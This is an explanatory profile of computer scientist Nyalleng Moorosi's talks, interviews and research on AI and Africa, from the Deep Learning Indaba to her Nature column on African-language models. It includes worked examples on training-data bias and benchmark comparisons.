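# Nyalleng Moorosi's talks, panels and interviews on AI and Africa

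## From the first Deep Learning Indaba to Google's Accra laboratory, 2017–2019

Nyalleng Moorosi is a computer scientist from Lesotho who helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers. She is now a senior researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. Her DAIR staff profile, *Nyalleng Moorosi*, describes her interest as building models that "center populations often regarded as peripheral". Since 2017 she has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) and Africa in podcasts, at conferences and in press interviews.

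### Data science at the CSIR

Moorosi lectured in computer science at Fort Hare University and worked as a software engineer at Thomson Reuters before she took up machine-learning research, according to the show notes for *DL Indaba*, a 2018 GCP Podcast episode she co-hosted. She did that research at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national science laboratory.

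Much of her work there served public bodies. According to a later speaker biography, CERN's *Moorosi, Nyalleng*, she worked with the South African park services on rhino poaching and with the South African Broadcasting Corporation on election sentiment analysis (automatically sorting posts or articles by the opinion they express). Her profile at a CSIR data-science programme, DSIDE's *Program Lead*, also lists predictive policing, which involved trying to forecast crime from social media data. She mentored work on Siphon, a tool that extracted reports of public-safety incidents from social media.

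Moorosi discussed two of her projects in a February 2018 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Data Science for Poaching Prevention and Disease Treatment with Nyalleng Moorosi* (2018). The host introduced the first, a rhino poaching project in Kruger National Park, as another case of predictive policing. The second was a health study of a drug treatment that, in the host's summary, was causing pancreatic cancer in South Africans. The conversation also covered the difficulty of collecting data and sparsity, or having too few recorded events to learn from. In a park as large as Kruger, for example, there are very few known poaching incidents for any one place and day. Moorosi worked on the rhino project from 2016 until 2018, according to the abstract of a later talk, Harvard CRCS's *Nyalleng Moorosi (Google AI)* (2021).

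### How a system learns from training data

In machine learning, a developer supplies examples instead of rules. To build an app that detects disease in cassava plants, for example, developers photograph thousands of leaves, and experts mark each photograph as healthy or diseased. The marked photographs are the training data, and the experts' marks are the ground truth, the answers the developers treat as correct. The program contains many adjustable numbers. At first these are arbitrary, and most of its answers are wrong. An automatic procedure compares each answer with the expert's mark and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop adjusting the numbers and test the program on photographs they had held back.

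The program learns what a diseased leaf looks like from examples rather than a written description, so it picks up whatever patterns the examples contain, including accidents of how people gathered them. If all the photographs come from one region, the program will fit that region's plants and light and may fail elsewhere. Records also have gaps. A poaching log holds only the incidents somebody found, and a social media feed holds only the opinions of people who post.

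### The first Indaba

Moorosi was still at the CSIR when she and seven colleagues organised the first Indaba, held at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg from 10 to 15 September 2017. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering. Three of the eight organisers came from the CSIR, three from Google or its sister company DeepMind, and two from South African universities.

The organisers started by counting the papers at NIPS, the field's leading conference (now NeurIPS), that had at least one author at an African research institution. According to their account of the event, Mohamed's *Strengthening African Machine Learning* (2017), they found none for 2016 and still none when they went back ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 1,000 authors at American institutions. The organisers admitted that their count was crude because it left out rejected papers, other conferences and the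 many African researchers who work abroad. It therefore reflects African institutions more than African talent. They also pointed to India, which had no papers at the conference in 2006 and about 20 authors a year a decade later.

Vukosi Marivate, a co-organiser and at the time a colleague of Moorosi's at the CSIR, later recalled on the GCP Podcast that the organisers had planned the first Indaba for 50 people and then for 200, but about 700 applied. Almost 300 people from 22 African countries took part. They spent the week in lectures and coding sessions and presented 157 research posters on subjects including malaria diagnosis, water shortages and the translation of local languages.

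The founders wanted Africans to stop being "receivers" of AI and become "owners, shapers and contributors", for two main reasons. The first was that Africans needed command of the technology to address their own societies' problems, which meant training students who could become researchers, supervisors and entrepreneurs. The second was algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated systems to reproduce the prejudices of the societies that build them. Mohamed argued that Africans could help detect and address such biases while a system was still being designed. Moorosi was one of the eight organisers who put their names to this shared position.

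Ownership was the most ambitious of these aims, and the Indaba pursued it with help from companies that already led the field. Its partners included Google, DeepMind and South Africa's Department of Science and Technology (CSIR, 2017). The organisers worried that participants might think they could only have successful careers abroad. For later years, they planned a careers fair with African universities, banks, mining firms and startups.

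In December 2017 Moorosi took part in the first Black in AI workshop, which ran alongside NIPS in Long Beach, California. Her role there is not entirely clear. In TWIML AI's *Black in AI 2018* (2018), the podcast's host, who attended the workshop, counted her among the speakers. Black in AI (2017) listed her on the review committee, but not among the keynote speakers or the researchers who gave talks. She may have spoken on the short closing panel, for which the schedule gave no names. The workshop accepted a poster by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had evaluated gender-classification systems across different groups of people.

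### Co-hosting a podcast at the 2018 Indaba

The second Indaba took place in Stellenbosch in September 2018. *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019) reports that about 1,300 people applied and the organisers accepted 571. Melanie Warrick, a host of Google's cloud-computing podcast, recorded an episode there with Moorosi and Willie Brink, a lecturer at Stellenbosch University, as guest co-hosts. The episode came out on 19 September (Google Cloud Podcast, 2018). Moorosi had just joined Google's AI team and had not yet moved to Ghana. She told Warrick she was pleased with the job because she could "continue to do machine learning and continue living in Africa".

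Moorosi called the Indaba a "yearly pilgrimage" on which researchers shared skills and celebrated one another's work. When Warrick asked which poster had stood out, she chose one by Steve Kroon and Herman Kamper of Stellenbosch on how much noise a deep network can tolerate and still learn. The paper was due to appear at NIPS that December. Mohamed and colleagues later said they believed it was one of the first two papers in the conference's main track to come entirely from African institutions, and they listed it among the Indaba's effects. The second Indaba, at least, can have had little to do with the paper's acceptance, since NIPS had already accepted it when Moorosi described it.

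In the first of the episode's two interviews, which did not include Moorosi, Warrick and Brink spoke with Marivate and Yasini Musa Ayami, a software engineer who had organised a smaller version of the Indaba in Zambia. Marivate said the founders had worried about the lack of African participation at the big conferences. Ayami talked about Tutuka, his app for village banks, in which neighbours pool small savings and lend them to one another at interest. The app had just won the Indaba's Maathai award for innovation. He also complained that when companies like Google recruit Africans, the recruits leave for Europe, and their own countries then hire European experts to solve local problems. A Google laboratory in Accra would allow recruits to work for the company without leaving Africa, as Moorosi did.

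In the second interview Moorosi questioned Andrea Bohmert, a partner at the South African venture-capital firm Knife Capital. She asked about women who invest in African AI ("Are you just the one data point?"), and Bohmert guessed that South Africa had three or four female investment partners. Moorosi then raised a doubt that she said always comes up, that the African market may not be ready. Bohmert replied that the ingredients were there but "they're not linked". She thought founders understood their problems and could build solutions, but many did not know how to price or sell them, and large local companies were reluctant to buy from startups. Bohmert's fund could put two or three million dollars into a company whose Silicon Valley rival might receive ten or fifteen, so its companies had to turn a profit early. Finally, Moorosi asked what drove Bohmert and which examples excited her.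 Bohmert spoke warmly about what drove her but did not name a company as an example.

Moorosi's closing remarks were much more confident than that exchange. "AI in Africa is happening," she said, and of its impact, "we already see the results". She had found the Maathai awards the most inspiring moment of the week, and she cited Ayami as someone who had ignored the obstacles and built something. His app, Tutuka, was good evidence of initiative but not yet of the effects of AI. Ayami had just told Warrick that it was a prototype and not yet on the market. Many of the women it was meant for could not read well enough to use it, and he was thinking of moving it to simple phone menus. He had yet to add machine learning, which he hoped to use once the app had collected enough transactions to build credit profiles that a bank would accept.

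Mohamed had given examples that better support her claim. He had pointed to the detection of cassava disease with cheap phones, and to a mobile service that used machine learning to answer health questions faster, especially on HIV. He added that such projects were often isolated and lacked the resources to reach their full effect, and Bohmert said something similar about startups.

Moorosi also spoke at a Women in Machine Learning evening that week, as she confirmed when Warrick mentioned it on air. The published line-up, Deep Learning Indaba's *Women in Machine Learning* (2018), lists five other speakers but not her, and her remarks do not seem to have been preserved. She told Warrick that she was a core organiser of the Women in Machine Learning workshop in Montreal that December, again alongside NIPS.

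### Diverse data and the Accra laboratory

Google announced the Accra laboratory in June 2018, citing the first Indaba as a sign of growing interest in machine learning on the continent. It officially opened in the second week of April 2019, as Mensah reported in *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with first AI centre in Ghana* (2019). Moustapha Cisse, a research scientist from Senegal, led the laboratory, and Moorosi was one of its first employees. She worked on inclusion and fairness in AI and on using satellite images to understand African cities, according to AMLD, a conference that later listed her as a speaker.

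Moorosi gave an interview around this time for Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans*. The article is undated, but it places Google's announcement in the previous year and describes the laboratory as open, so it dates from 2019. April is the most likely month because other reporters were touring the building then, including Moyo, who wrote *How Google is using AI to solve African problems* (2019).

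Moorosi told Techpoint Africa that an algorithm depends on the data people feed it. "The more diverse sets of data used in building it," she said, the more accurately it represents its intended users. The writer also paraphrased her as stressing the importance of Africans in building AI.

The first claim follows from the way training works. Training usually adjusts a program's numbers to lower the average error over all the examples, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. Suppose that 95 percent of the photographs used to train a face-recognition system show people from group A and 5 percent show people from group B. If the system is wrong about 1 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, the average error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, or 2.95 percent. If the test photographs have the same mix, the developers see a system that is right about 97 percent of the time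 and may well release it. With equal numbers from both groups, the same error rates would give an average of 20.5 percent. Reducing the errors on group B would then lower the average much more, and the developers would notice if training failed to do so.

But diverse data do not guarantee a fair system. If the labels for group B are wrong, training on more examples from group B will reinforce the errors. The test data must also be diverse, and someone has to check the results for each group separately.

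Moorosi raised a harder problem in a CNN report of the same month, which the US television station WTKR carried as *Google has opened its first Africa Artificial Intelligence lab in Ghana* (2019). She said that developers build for the neighbourhood they know and forget that a successful product may end up "deployed to foreign neighborhoods". Her comments to Techpoint Africa were about the users whom developers had in mind. A data set can represent those users perfectly and still leave out everyone who adopts the product later. She told CNN that the best way forward was "to have diverse teams working on these algorithms", since someone has to notice who is missing before anyone can collect the data. The reporter's example was Google Photos, which in 2015 had labelled pictures of black people as "gorillas".

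She said all this as a Google employee, to reporters covering the launch of a Google laboratory. The arithmetic is correct regardless of her employer, but the remedies she named, more African data and more African staff, were ones Google could adopt while keeping control of its systems. Including more Africans in data gathering also has a drawback, because a large foreign company then holds more information about them. WTKR asked Cisse about privacy, and he answered that algorithms had to be fair, transparent and respectful of users' privacy.

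On the question of who benefits, Cisse said the laboratory would publish most of its research and release its code so that anyone could build on it. Researchers at Makerere University in Uganda had already used TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, to build a program that detects cassava disease. In the Indaba's terms, that made them contributors and perhaps shapers. They owned what they had built with the software, but Google still decided what it would release next.

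## The CERN conversations on faulty data and amplified harm, 2020–2021

Moorosi's next recorded appearances were research talks. In 2020 she spoke about neighbourhoods in Lagos and Johannesburg at Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference in Lausanne. In her abstract, she named "the problem of residency" in Lagos and the way Johannesburg had evolved since its residence laws changed in 1994. In April 2021 she gave an online seminar at Harvard on the CSIR's attempts to build AI for public bodies, with the rhino project as her example. In the abstract, which Harvard CRCS published, she promised to cover losses as well as wins. She also wanted to highlight both the social and technical tools that such work needs when budgets, deadlines and scope keep changing.

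Later that year she discussed the ethics of AI more generally with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN was starting Sparks!, a yearly forum where specialists from different fields discuss one theme. The first theme was "future intelligence". The pandemic delayed the first forum from 2020 to 17 and 18 September 2021.

### The debate with S. Matthew Liao

CERN introduced the theme with a six-part podcast hosted by Mark Rayner and Abha Eli Phoboo, with two guests per episode. In the fifth, they paired Moorosi, then still at Google, with S. Matthew Liao, a philosopher who directs the Center for Bioethics at New York University. According to CERN's *#5 Ethical AI*, the two debated the balance between personal moral agency (a person's capacity to make choices and answer for them), human rights and corporate responsibility.

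In the episode summary, Moorosi said that violations of privacy, false accusations of crime, misdiagnosis and false news all existed before AI, but "what AI has done is amplify all this, and make it bigger". Rayner's *Forging the future of AI* (2021), a preview of the forum for the magazine CERN Courier, includes the same words. Rayner also hosted the podcast, so both quotations may well come from one conversation.

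Liao proposed judging such harms by starting from human rights, a "basic minimum" that everyone must have access to. He told Rayner that this would make many of the problems easier to handle. Under this approach, a system that works well for most people can still be unacceptable if it pushes a few below the minimum.

Liao also warned against "ethics washing". He said people need to understand ethical principles, not just list them, because otherwise the principles "sound good but they don't have any bite". For example, if a lender promised fairness without saying whether it meant approving the same share of applicants from two groups or making mistakes at the same rate for both, hardly any decision could break the promise. Anja Kaspersen, a former director of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, raised the same danger at the forum itself.

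The episode summary does not include either guest's view of what companies owe the public. Moorosi's would have been especially interesting because she did ethics work at one of the companies concerned.

### Does AI make old harms bigger?

The first half of Moorosi's claim is true, since police accused innocent people and doctors made wrong diagnoses long before AI. It is harder to tell whether AI has increased these harms, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

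Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10 percent of patients and a program misdiagnoses 5 percent. If the program replaces the doctors for 100,000 patients, misdiagnoses fall from 10,000 to 5,000. If it instead examines 100,000 people who would never have seen a doctor, it adds 5,000 misdiagnoses, along with 95,000 correct diagnoses. AI is therefore most likely to amplify a harm when it makes possible things that were previously too expensive to do. Surveillance and false news fit this description well, because police can search far more faces with software than officers could compare by eye, and a propagandist can produce false articles at almost no cost. Misdiagnosis fits less well, since a good program could reduce it.

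Automation can also spread a single mistake. A person turned down by one prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but that will not help if all the banks use the same faulty program. Human decisions are often poor too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman opened the forum's public event by discussing errors in human decision-making and asked whether AI could be the solution. He added that algorithms might not cope with the complexity of the decisions people face, as CERN Courier's *Multidisciplinary CERN forum tackles AI* (2021) reported. Moorosi's quoted remarks include no figures that would show whether automated decisions are better or worse than human ones in any of her four examples.

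### The forum and existential risk

Forty-nine people took part in the forum, in person or online. They spent the first day in group discussions on six themes, ranging from ethics to creativity. CERN had journalists record the discussions for a summary report, which became Gillies's *Sparks! The Serendipity Forum at CERN, First edition* (2021). The second day was a public webcast of short talks and debates.

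Rayner counted Moorosi among the participants, but there is no good evidence that she gave a public talk. According to the event page, CERN's *Sparks!* (2021), the organisers invited only some participants to speak, while the others could watch and join a question session. *Sparking the future of artificial intelligence*, CERN's account written after the event, gives an incomplete list of speakers that includes Kahneman, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but not Moorosi.

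Tallinn described AI as one of the most worrying existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Neither Rayner nor CERN Courier quotes Moorosi on the subject. Before the forum, participants were asked when AI would reach human level, and Rayner reported their answers without names. One gave a range of 2050 to 2100 with 90 percent confidence, and another called this "delightfully the wrong question". Moorosi's claim about amplification concerned harms that people already suffer, and it is compatible with either accepting or rejecting Tallinn's view of the longer-term danger.

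### Errors in the ground truth

She also told Rayner that what developers call the ground truth, the answers from which systems learn, is "actually a system that is full of errors". Rayner introduced the remark by saying that a program's decisions are only as good as its training, whether it is deciding who deserves a loan or judging if a particle collision hints at physics beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces.

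An invented example shows why such errors are hard to notice. A bank has records of 1,000 past loan applicants, each labelled good or bad. Eighty people who would have repaid are wrongly labelled bad, and the other labels are right. The bank trains one model that reproduces every label. A second model somehow judges every applicant correctly.

| Model | Score against the bank's labels | Score against the truth |
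|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100% | 92% |
| Judges every applicant correctly | 92% | 100% |

The bank can see only the first column of scores, so it will choose the worse model. It may never discover the mistake, because applicants it refuses have no chance to show they would have repaid.

The damage depends on where the errors fall. Suppose all 80 wrongly labelled people come from one township, which had 200 good applicants. The copying model then rejects 40 percent of the township's good applicants and none from anywhere else. Checking the results by area, normally a sensible precaution, will not reveal this, because the test labels contain the same errors.

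Random errors do less harm. If nothing about the 80 people distinguishes them from other good applicants, a model that learns general patterns will be mostly unaffected by the wrong labels and may be more accurate than its training labels. Rayner's statement that decisions are only as good as the training is therefore a little too strong. It holds best for systematic errors, such as those that follow an old prejudice, because a model can learn those as a pattern.

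### How official categories hid South Africa's townships

Moorosi also co-authored *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which dealt with flawed ground truth in practice. The team assembled 6,768 satellite images of South Africa from 2006 to 2017 and labelled the 550 from 2011. Moorosi is fourth of the five authors, with Google Research as her affiliation. She had hired the lead author, Raesetje Sefala, at the CSIR in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). Sefala grew up in a township in Limpopo province, a few miles from white families in large houses.

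Spatial apartheid is the separation of neighbourhoods that apartheid left behind. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, the government forced Black, Coloured (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) and Indian South Africans out of urban areas and into townships on the outskirts. It gave them small plots of uniform size and spent much less on their neighbourhoods than on white ones. South Africa repealed the apartheid laws in 1991, but the townships remain, and most of their households are still poor.

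Official land categories made townships hard to find in the data. The national statistics agency divides the country into small areas of 100 to 250 households and assigns each area one of 11 land uses. It put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, "formal residential". The government uses the census to allocate public spending, and MIT Technology Review reported that grouping the two together in effect hides the townships and deprives their residents of clinics, schools and green space.

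This differs from the error in the loan example. A township is a formal residential area, so the official label is true, but it omits the distinction that matters. A program trained on these labels could match every one and still be unable to tell a township from a suburb.

Sefala and colleagues started with the 1,655 places that contained formal residential areas. They recruited ten graduate students from the University of the Witwatersrand, with at least one from each of the nine provinces. Every student reviewed the whole list and marked the places they believed to be townships, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. A place counted as a township if at least three students marked it, or if one student did and Wikipedia or another source also listed it as a township.

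The team then trained a neural network to assign a land use to every pixel, with the corrected official map as ground truth. It was right for 61 percent of pixels, which sounds respectable. But farmland made up 57 percent of the training pixels, so a program could score well by answering "farm" most of the time. To allow for this, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far a result exceeds chance:

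κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means a model does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The first model's kappa was 0.015. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced an accuracy of about 60 percent, so the network had learned almost nothing useful.

One problem was that the official map showed how land was zoned but not what stood on it. Empty land zoned for industry looks like any other empty land. The researchers added a record of 12.5 million buildings, which the electricity company Eskom had made with the CSIR. Around each building they drew a circle roughly the size of a suburban house and its yard, and labelled the circle with the land use of its area. They labelled everything outside the circles as background. With these labels, accuracy rose to 93 percent and kappa to 0.63.

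Finally, they merged the 12 classes into four: wealthy neighbourhoods, non-wealthy neighbourhoods, nonresidential buildings and background. Accuracy reached 96 percent and kappa 0.76. Kappa is again the more informative figure, because background covers 97.6 percent of the finished dataset and a program that labelled every pixel as background would be that accurate.

The gains are real, but some of them came from reducing 12 classes to four, which are easier to tell apart. All the scores also measure agreement with the team's own labels, which contain errors. The students had to remember which places were townships in 2011. An earlier check of the building records found false-positive rates as high as 17 percent in rural areas. The wealthy class includes all farms, because farms sell for high prices, so a farm labourer's cottage counts as part of a wealthy neighbourhood.

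Sefala noticed from her own experience that her algorithms were failing to identify certain townships, including the one where she grew up, and she used what she knew to refine them, as Harrisberg reported in *The African software developers using AI to fight inequality*. This supports Moorosi's earlier argument for diverse teams, because a researcher who had never lived in a township could easily have accepted the official category and the high score that came with it.

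The team also used the dataset to study Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg, by comparing 2011 with 2017. They estimated that about 60 percent of newly developed land had become wealthy neighbourhoods and about 30 percent non-wealthy ones. Other research on the region had also found that wealthy housing dominated construction. But the team had no labels for 2017, so they could not measure the model's accuracy for that year. They also estimated that only about 45 percent of the pixels that were wealthy in 2011 were still wealthy in 2017, which is hard to believe because cities rarely change that fast. Model error and the sharper 2017 images probably explain much of this low figure. Sefala and colleagues called the results preliminary and named the difference in resolution as a possible source of error.

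The project was cheap by the standards of the field. A comparable map of the Chesapeake Bay watershed in the United States, an area about a seventh the size of South Africa, had cost $1.3 million. Sefala had a master's scholarship from South African public bodies, and a research award and computing credits from Google. The project also had a graphics card, the prize for best poster at the 2018 Indaba.

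A map of poor neighbourhoods can also be used against the people who live in them. Sefala and colleagues warned that insurers could charge marginalised communities more, that lenders could base decisions on satellite images and that armed forces could use the images to choose targets. In those cases AI would amplify an old harm, as Moorosi had described to CERN. The team therefore released the data only for non-commercial use, to people who explain their purpose on a request form. The team can refuse requests, but it cannot stop a company from buying satellite images and building a similar map.

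In January 2024 DAIR shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute, which was using it to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment, according to MIT Technology Review. DAIR has also put the neighbourhood labels on an online map, where anyone can report a label they think is wrong.

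## The case for building African AI in Africa, 2022–2024

### From Google to DAIR

Moorosi worked at Google, first with the Google Brain research group and then with the Ethical AI team, according to a biography from DS-I Africa (2024), a health-data consortium whose November 2024 meeting she attended. Gebru co-led the Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Google "pushed her out of the company", as the Associated Press put it in an interview published by Fortune (2022). Moorosi and Gebru had also worked together on the township paper.

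Gebru launched DAIR a year later, on 2 December 2021. According to DAIR's launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she wanted researchers around the world to set their own agenda and work from within their own communities. She believed AI's harms were preventable if people with different perspectives helped build and deploy it. The Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation, all based in the United States, funded the institute. DAIR was therefore independent of the big technology companies, but its African researchers still relied on funding from abroad.

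Moorosi joined some time after the launch and was a research fellow there by November 2024. The institute's purpose suits her interest in populations "often regarded as peripheral". Such a population can be very large. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) reported that Hausa has more than 70 million speakers in West Africa, but AI developers class it as low-resource because it has little digital text to train on. *Africa has thousands of languages*, Peters' later report for CNN, quoted a commercial explanation from Chinasa Okolo, founder of the research institute Technēculturǎ. Okolo said Swahili has more speakers than Finnish, but Finland is a better market for Apple and Google.

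### When a problem merits AI

Moorosi's best-documented talk from these years was her keynote at a public forum of the CDAC Network in Nairobi on 2 December 2024. The network's members work on communication with people affected by disasters. The programme (CDAC Network, 2024) also listed her on a panel with Patrick Gathara of The New Humanitarian, the data advocate Angeline Akai and Monica Nthiga, formerly of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team.

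Moorosi spoke about what technology looks like "when we build for ourselves", wrote Macharia, one of the forum's planners, in *CDAC Network reflects on AI ethics, communication with disaster-affected communities*. She showed a project that mapped the distances between healthcare facilities and different types of neighbourhood in Cape Town. She said that not every problem merits AI, because it is expensive and can make matters worse. She proposed using it only when the problem is large and can be modelled mathematically, and people who know the subject are available.

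The Cape Town project fits these conditions well. A city has far too many homes to check by hand, distance is easy to calculate, and health workers can judge whether the results make sense. The conditions are less effective at preventing harm. Police who want to forecast crime meet all three, since they have a large problem, plenty of statistics and experienced officers. Their forecasts could still send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods simply because earlier patrols had recorded more crime there. Moorosi's warning about making matters worse does cover this case.

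She joined the network's board the following year, as CDAC Network's *CDAC welcomes six new board members for 2025!* (2025) announced.

### The Nature column

Ten days after the Nairobi talk, Nature published Moorosi's one-page column *Better data sets won't solve the problem* (2024), in which she argued that "we need AI for Africa to be developed in Africa". According to its summary, big technology companies' language models "consistently underperform in African languages", and the time has come for local solutions. Journal editors often write titles and summaries, so the exact wording may not be hers.

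The argument is that large companies' models do worse in African languages, that better data alone will not fix this, and that local development will do better. The title and summary imply the last claim but do not state it. Someone could also favour local AI for reasons such as ownership, even if it performed no better.

In 2019 Moorosi told Techpoint Africa that more diverse data make an algorithm represent its users more accurately. The column is compatible with that, since good data can be necessary without being enough. But her emphasis had moved from the data to the people who build the models.

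### Do large models do worse in African languages?

More than 98 percent of African languages have no support in the major language models, and only four are supported consistently, according to African Business. Peters reported that only 42 have any support. In their survey *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025) likewise found the benefits of these models "largely absent" for the continent's 2,000 low-resource languages.

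For languages with more data, researchers can compare test scores. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026), a University of Cape Town paper, reports results for Llama-3.1-70B, a general model that Meta released in July 2024. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All scores below are out of 100.

| Task for Llama-3.1-70B | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho |
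|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a sentence's topic | 88.3 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| Identify what a user wants | 84.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 23.3 |
| Answer knowledge questions | 76.4 | 34.2 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Solve maths word problems | 86.8 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 32.8 |

These are large gaps. The knowledge questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25. The maths problems are translations of the same questions, so most of the loss must come from the language rather than the arithmetic.

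Afrikaans is an exception. Llama scored 85.6 on identifying sentence topics in Afrikaans, almost as high as in English. Afrikaans has fewer than half as many native speakers in South Africa as isiZulu, but Lombard and colleagues found nearly eight times as much usable text in it. It is also closely related to Dutch and more distantly to English, so a model can reuse much of what it learned from them. The gap seems to depend more on available text and related languages than on whether a language is African.

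"Consistently" is also a little too strong. Aya-101, a 101-language model from the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, scored 94.6 on isiXhosa news topics and 87.1 on English ones. The articles differed between languages, so the scores do not prove that Aya is better at isiXhosa, but they show no sign of a deficit on that task.

Evidence from three or four languages is a weak basis for conclusions about the other 2,000. *AfroBench* (2023) is much broader, with 15 tasks and 22 datasets in 64 African languages, though that is still only about 3 percent of the continent's total. Its tasks range from classifying text to mathematical reasoning. It compares general models, prompted both with and without worked examples, to smaller models that specialise in single tasks.

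The Llama results are a fair test of what Moorosi wrote, because the model came out less than five months before her column. Lombard and colleagues did not test the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable in general, so their results cannot show how much of the gap remains.

### Would better data be enough?

A shortage of text explains part of the problem. Peters reported that Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles in English and 335 in Tigrinya, which has about 9 million speakers. If this shortage causes bad results, more data should improve them.

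African Next Voices is a large attempt to supply it. Over two years, teams in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. They sometimes gave people scripts, but more often recorded and transcribed their replies to prompts. Written material in isiNdebele was so scarce that the South African team, led by Vukosi Marivate, used a government manual for goat herders to help write its prompts.

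The recordings could make a large difference to a language like isiNdebele, for which the Cape Town researchers had found fewer than 820,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The recordings average 500 hours per language, or about 3 million words at 100 words a minute. If isiNdebele received an average share, the transcripts would increase its supply of text several times over. Google's WAXAL, another collection of African speech, could help in the same way.

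The companies were also adding languages without waiting for local alternatives. Six weeks before Moorosi's column appeared, Google announced voice tools for 15 more African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Tswana. The tools would let 300 million more Africans use the web by voice, according to Global Voices' *Why tech giants must do more for African language inclusion* (2024).

Large multilingual models also have the advantage of being able to apply what they learn in one language to another. They use the same parameters for every language, and words with similar meanings often produce similar patterns inside them. What a model learns about malaria from English text can therefore help it answer a question in isiZulu. Researchers created AfroXLMR, for example, by continuing to train XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook, on African languages. Its 270-million-parameter version scored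 94.7 on isiXhosa news topics, against 87.0 for AfriBERTa, which its developers had trained from scratch on African languages. AfroXLMR is about twice as large, which may account for some of the difference.

The Cape Town team's own results on this transfer are mixed. When the researchers trained their model on news in several languages together, its isiXhosa score rose from 73.2 to 78.5. They credited closely related Bantu languages for the gain, but the only other language in the news data they list is English. On a different task, finding the names of people and places, training on several languages together cut the isiXhosa score from 48.4 to 24.8.

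Moorosi's claim is stronger where the missing knowledge is hard to write down. "There's a lot of contextual knowledge, there is little documentation," she told CNN. As an example, she said that someone from Ghana or Lesotho might not know that the St George's cross is associated with right-wing politics in Britain. DAIR researchers had found that social media companies failed to remove hate speech linked to ethnic violence in Ethiopia partly because neither their automated systems nor their human moderators could recognise the slang.

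People also mix languages in everyday speech. Researchers who interviewed and observed designers in six African countries found that a single Yorùbá word in an English prompt could produce a mistranslation or an unrelated answer, according to Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026). Collecting more pure English and pure Yorùbá text would not necessarily fix this.

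But people who know the slang can label it, and people who mix languages can record how they speak, which would produce better data sets. Moorosi's title is therefore convincing if "better data" means more text from the web. It is much less convincing if the term includes material that local experts collect and check, because most of what she wanted from local development would already have gone into that data.

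### Does local development do better?

The Cape Town model, MzansiLM, is a direct test. It is a decoder-only model, the design behind chatbots, which produces text one token at a time. It has only 125 million parameters and covers all eleven of South Africa's official written languages. The researchers trained it from scratch in about 27 hours on four graphics processors, which is well within a university's means.

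They then fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of particular tasks. The table shows its best isiXhosa score on each task beside those of larger models. The first row uses BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human-written answer. A dash means no score was reported.

| isiXhosa task | MzansiLM (0.125 billion parameters) | Llama (70 billion) | Aya-101 (13 billion) | AfroXLMR-large (0.55 billion) |
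|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn data into sentences | 20.7 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Find names in text | 48.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| Identify news topics | 78.5 | 68.4 | 94.6 | 97.3 |
| Label parts of speech | 30.5 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| Answer questions on a passage | 29.4 | 41.3 | 65.9 | – |
| Solve maths word problems | 2.4 | 18.8 | 4.4 | – |

MzansiLM beat a model more than 100 times its size at turning data into isiXhosa sentences. It also beat Llama, a model 560 times its size, at finding names in text, but that comparison was uneven. MzansiLM had been fine-tuned on 5,718 labelled isiXhosa examples of the task, while Llama was given only a prompt. Before fine-tuning, MzansiLM scored zero. The result on names shows the value of labelled examples, which a developer anywhere could use.

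MzansiLM lost badly on tasks that need broader knowledge or reasoning, and its reading-comprehension score was close to the 25 that guessing would produce. It also lost by wide margins on identifying names and news topics to AfroXLMR-large, an encoder-only model, which reads a whole passage and labels it but cannot hold a conversation. Lombard and colleagues concluded that encoder-only models remain the better choice for classification, and presented MzansiLM as a baseline for future research rather than a replacement.

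Although the model was built in Cape Town, its training text also reflected the web's imbalances. Afrikaans and English make up 84 percent of it. When the researchers limited each to 25 percent, results got worse, presumably because the loss of good text outweighed the benefit of better balance. Most of the words came from web crawls, and less than half a percent came from the curated collection that South Africa's own language programme had produced.

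Moorosi told CNN that a general model built from little data would make many mistakes, but a specialised local model could be very accurate within its limits. Specialising leaves more data for each topic. In the African Next Voices figures, 500 hours of speech provide half an hour per topic when spread over 1,000 topics, but 100 hours per topic when spread over five. The project's teams similarly concentrated on subjects such as health and agriculture.

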